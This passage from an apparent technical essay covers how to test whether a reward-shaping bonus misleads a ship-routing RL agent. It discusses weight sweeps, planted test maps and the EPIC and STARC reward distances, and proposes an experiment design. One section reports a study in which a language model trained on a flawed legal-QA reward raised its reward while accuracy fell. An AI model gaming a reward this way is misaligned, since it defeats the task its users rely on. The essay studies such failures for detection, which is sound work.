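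An ablation compares only two weights, and the best route can change suddenly between them. A sweep instead trains agents at several weights and plots task performance against the weight. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* includes a sweep on Atari games, with scores scaled so that 100% is human performance.

| Weight of the bonus | Median score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 152.6% |
| 0.1 | 153.8% |
| 0.25 | 154.1% |
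| 0.5 | 156.6% |
| 1 | 143.9% |
| 2 | 99.5% |

The four-point gain at a weight of 0.5 may be due to the random seed, since the same method at 0.5 scored 109.1% with another seed, a difference of 47 points. More runs would be needed to tell whether 0.5 is the best weight, and even to confirm the drop at a weight of 2.

If performance falls as the shaping weight increases, the curve alone doesn't show whether the term changed the best policy or made learning harder. In *SLOPE* (2026), performance peaked at a weight of 1 and then declined, although the method is built on potential-based shaping. A correct potential-based term leaves the best policy unchanged at any weight, so the decline can mean that learning became harder. Exact planning would show whether the best policy had also changed.

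A sweep on one map is also weak evidence about another, since the weight at which the best route changes depends on the routes available.

### Planting a quiet shortcut

The designer can build maps where the best route is known to be quiet. One map might have a quiet passage of 100 steps and a busy one of 120. A second map keeps the same coastline but swaps the traffic, so the shorter passage is now the busy one. If the ship takes the longer passage on the first map and the shorter one on the second, it is following the traffic. Repeating the test with busy passages of 105, 110, 120 and 150 steps gives a direct estimate of the break-even detour.

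*Optimistic Policy Regularization* tested a shaping term designed to favour the wrong actions. With the term's weight held at 2, agents ended with a progress score of −0.805, compared with 0.995 for agents without shaping. When the term faded out, agents trained with it recovered to 0.990.

Test maps shouldn't all be difficult ones. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method of searching for driving situations that expose a flawed reward. The method worked better than picking situations that looked hard. In one case, the automated car crashed on a nearly empty road with only two other cars. For ships, a test in calm open water may expose a flawed reward as well as one in a narrow strait.

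A test map with a shorter, quiet route planted in it can show that the bonus can mislead the ship, but not how often it will do so. To estimate that, the designer also has to count how many real voyages have a shorter route that few ships use.

### Logging the proxy and the task separately

During training, the program can record the total from each reward term alongside the task outcomes. If the frequency term's total rises while arrival times worsen, the designer can notice early enough to stop the run.

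Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, kept such records while training a language model on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended on citations, legal jargon and length, but not on whether the answer was right. As the reward rose, accuracy on test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with an answer in the required form fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

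The researchers also logged a "true reward" of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, which stayed almost flat. On the test questions, its average would have been about 0.10 before training (50% right, 40% wrong) and 0.03 afterwards (7.2% right, 3.7% wrong). This small change hid a collapse in the answer rate, which fell from 90% to about 11%. For a ship, average fuel per completed voyage could hide a similar failure if only the easy voyages still reach port, so the log should record arrivals separately.

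Sahoo and Shenk also tried two summary measures. The first, the correlation between proxy and true reward, stayed near zero throughout, which shows that the two were unrelated but does not show when the damage began. The second, the "regret gap", puts both rewards on the same scale and subtracts the rise in true reward from the rise in proxy reward. The scaling assumes that the two rise together during the first tenth of training, which is doubtful when the true reward hardly moved.

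### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The tests so far are based on the agent's behaviour, whereas a reward-distance measure compares two reward functions directly, such as the task reward with and without the bonus. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because a potential-based term can change every reward without changing the best policy.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). EPIC converts each reward to a standard form, removing any potential-based term. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of moves. The distance between the rewards is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1 and does not depend on their scale.

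EPIC builds the standard form by averaging rewards over moves between randomly chosen states, including impossible moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate on impossible moves because they are so unlike its training data. For the ship agent, EPIC would need the frequency bonus for sailing from one end of the Gulf to the other in a single step, but the traffic graph has no such edge. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the case where few moves are possible.

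Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of measures that take account of how the environment really works. One version replaces the reward for action a in state s with the average, over possible next states s′, of

R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

where V is the return that some fixed policy, such as moving at random, would earn from each state. Adding a potential Φ to the reward lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the potential cancels out. The program then divides each result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two. This distance is zero only when the rewards rank all policies in the same order. EPIC can give a positive distance even then.

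STARC also limits how much performance a designer can lose. Let J₁ be the return under the task reward and J₂ the return with the bonus. If an agent switches from policy π₁ to π₂ and J₂ doesn't fall, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) × distance

The constant U depends on the environment and the version of STARC, but not on the two rewards. The limit applies to any such switch, whether or not training has finished. Skalse and colleagues also proved a converse, that there is always a switch that loses at least a fixed multiple of the distance.

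The earlier choice among a quiet route of 100 steps, a busy one of 120 and a wandering quiet one of 150 can serve as a small example if we treat it as a single decision. The task returns are −100, −120 and −150. Subtracting their average, which is what a ship choosing at random would earn, leaves 23.3, 3.3 and −26.7. The size of this list, the square root of the sum of its squares, is 35.6. A bonus of 0.5 per busy step changes the returns to −100, −60 and −150. Subtracting their average leaves 3.3, 43.3 and −46.7, a list of size 63.8. If we divide each list by its size, the distance between the two is 0.84, where 2 would mean opposite rewards.

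Two policies' probabilities for the three routes can differ by at most √2, measured the same way. The loss therefore can't exceed 35.6 × √2 × distance, or about 50.3 times the distance.

| Added term | STARC distance | Limit on the loss | Largest possible loss | Loss after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 per busy step | 0.26 | 13.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 per busy step | 0.84 | 42.3 | 33.3 | 20 |

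The "largest possible loss" is the most task return the agent can lose by switching policies without lowering its total reward. With a bonus of 0.1, the quiet route is still best, but the distance isn't zero because the bonus reverses the order of some worse policies. The distance therefore indicates what could go wrong during training, and the designer has to check separately whether the bonus changes the best policy.

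In larger environments, the designer has to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimates can be poor. Skalse and colleagues compared a reward for a simulated robot arm with a copy that differed only by a potential-based term. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was 0.90. For a reward with a second, false target, the estimate was 1.26. Sampling noise can only raise these estimates, so they can still be used to rank rewards but not to calculate the limit. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC measure and 0.778 for EPIC.

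### The experiment the ship-routing study lacks

A direct test of the ship agent would vary the weight of the frequency term and keep the other five terms fixed. Suitable weights are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the published value. With these weights, the bonus is at most 0.75 per step even if "edge weight" means a count, which is below the step penalty of 1.

The traffic graph needs an edge between every pair of neighbouring water cells, with no bonus on edges that no ship has sailed. If those edges are missing, the action mask and the progress term could keep the ship in the lanes whatever the weight of the bonus.

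The test voyages would include the published routes and the planted maps, with wind from days not used in training. For each voyage, the designer would record whether the ship arrived, its fuel use and its travel time. The designer should also replay every route at a fixed 14 knots to separate the effect of the path from that of speed. To test the safety argument, the designer could add charted depths to the simulator without showing them to the agent, then count how often the ship enters water that is too shallow for it.

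Three seeds, as in the published study, are too few for this comparison. If the bonus had no effect, all three results would still point in the same direction a quarter of the time. With ten seeds, the chance that nine or more would do so is about 2%. Testing five weights with ten seeds each takes 50 training runs, compared with 27 in the published study.

The designer should name the main comparison in advance, which here is the published weight against a weight of zero. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), one of the three rewards did worst with all three seeds, which would happen by chance one time in 27. That figure is valid because the researchers had chosen which reward to test before they saw the results.

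The margin for "no effect" also has to be set beforehand, say 1% of fuel and time. If the 95% confidence interval extends beyond the margin on both sides, the experiment is inconclusive.

| Published weight compared with no bonus | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| More fuel or time, and no fewer shallow cells entered | Harm |
| More fuel or time, but fewer shallow cells entered | A safety preference with a known price |
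| Less fuel or time, or more arrivals, with nothing else worse | Benefit |
| Same final results, reached with less training | Benefit for learning only, so the bonus could fade out |
| Fuel and time within 1%, other results unchanged, on planted maps too | No effect, so the designer can drop the bonus |
| Harm on the planted maps only | A risk that depends on how often real voyages have a shorter quiet route |

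Before training, the designer can calculate exactly which route scores highest at each weight. On the planted map with routes of 100 and 120 steps, the break-even bonus of 0.167 per step falls between weights of 0.25 and 0.5 if the program uses counts. If trained ships still take the quiet route at the published weight, they have only failed to find the highest-scoring route.
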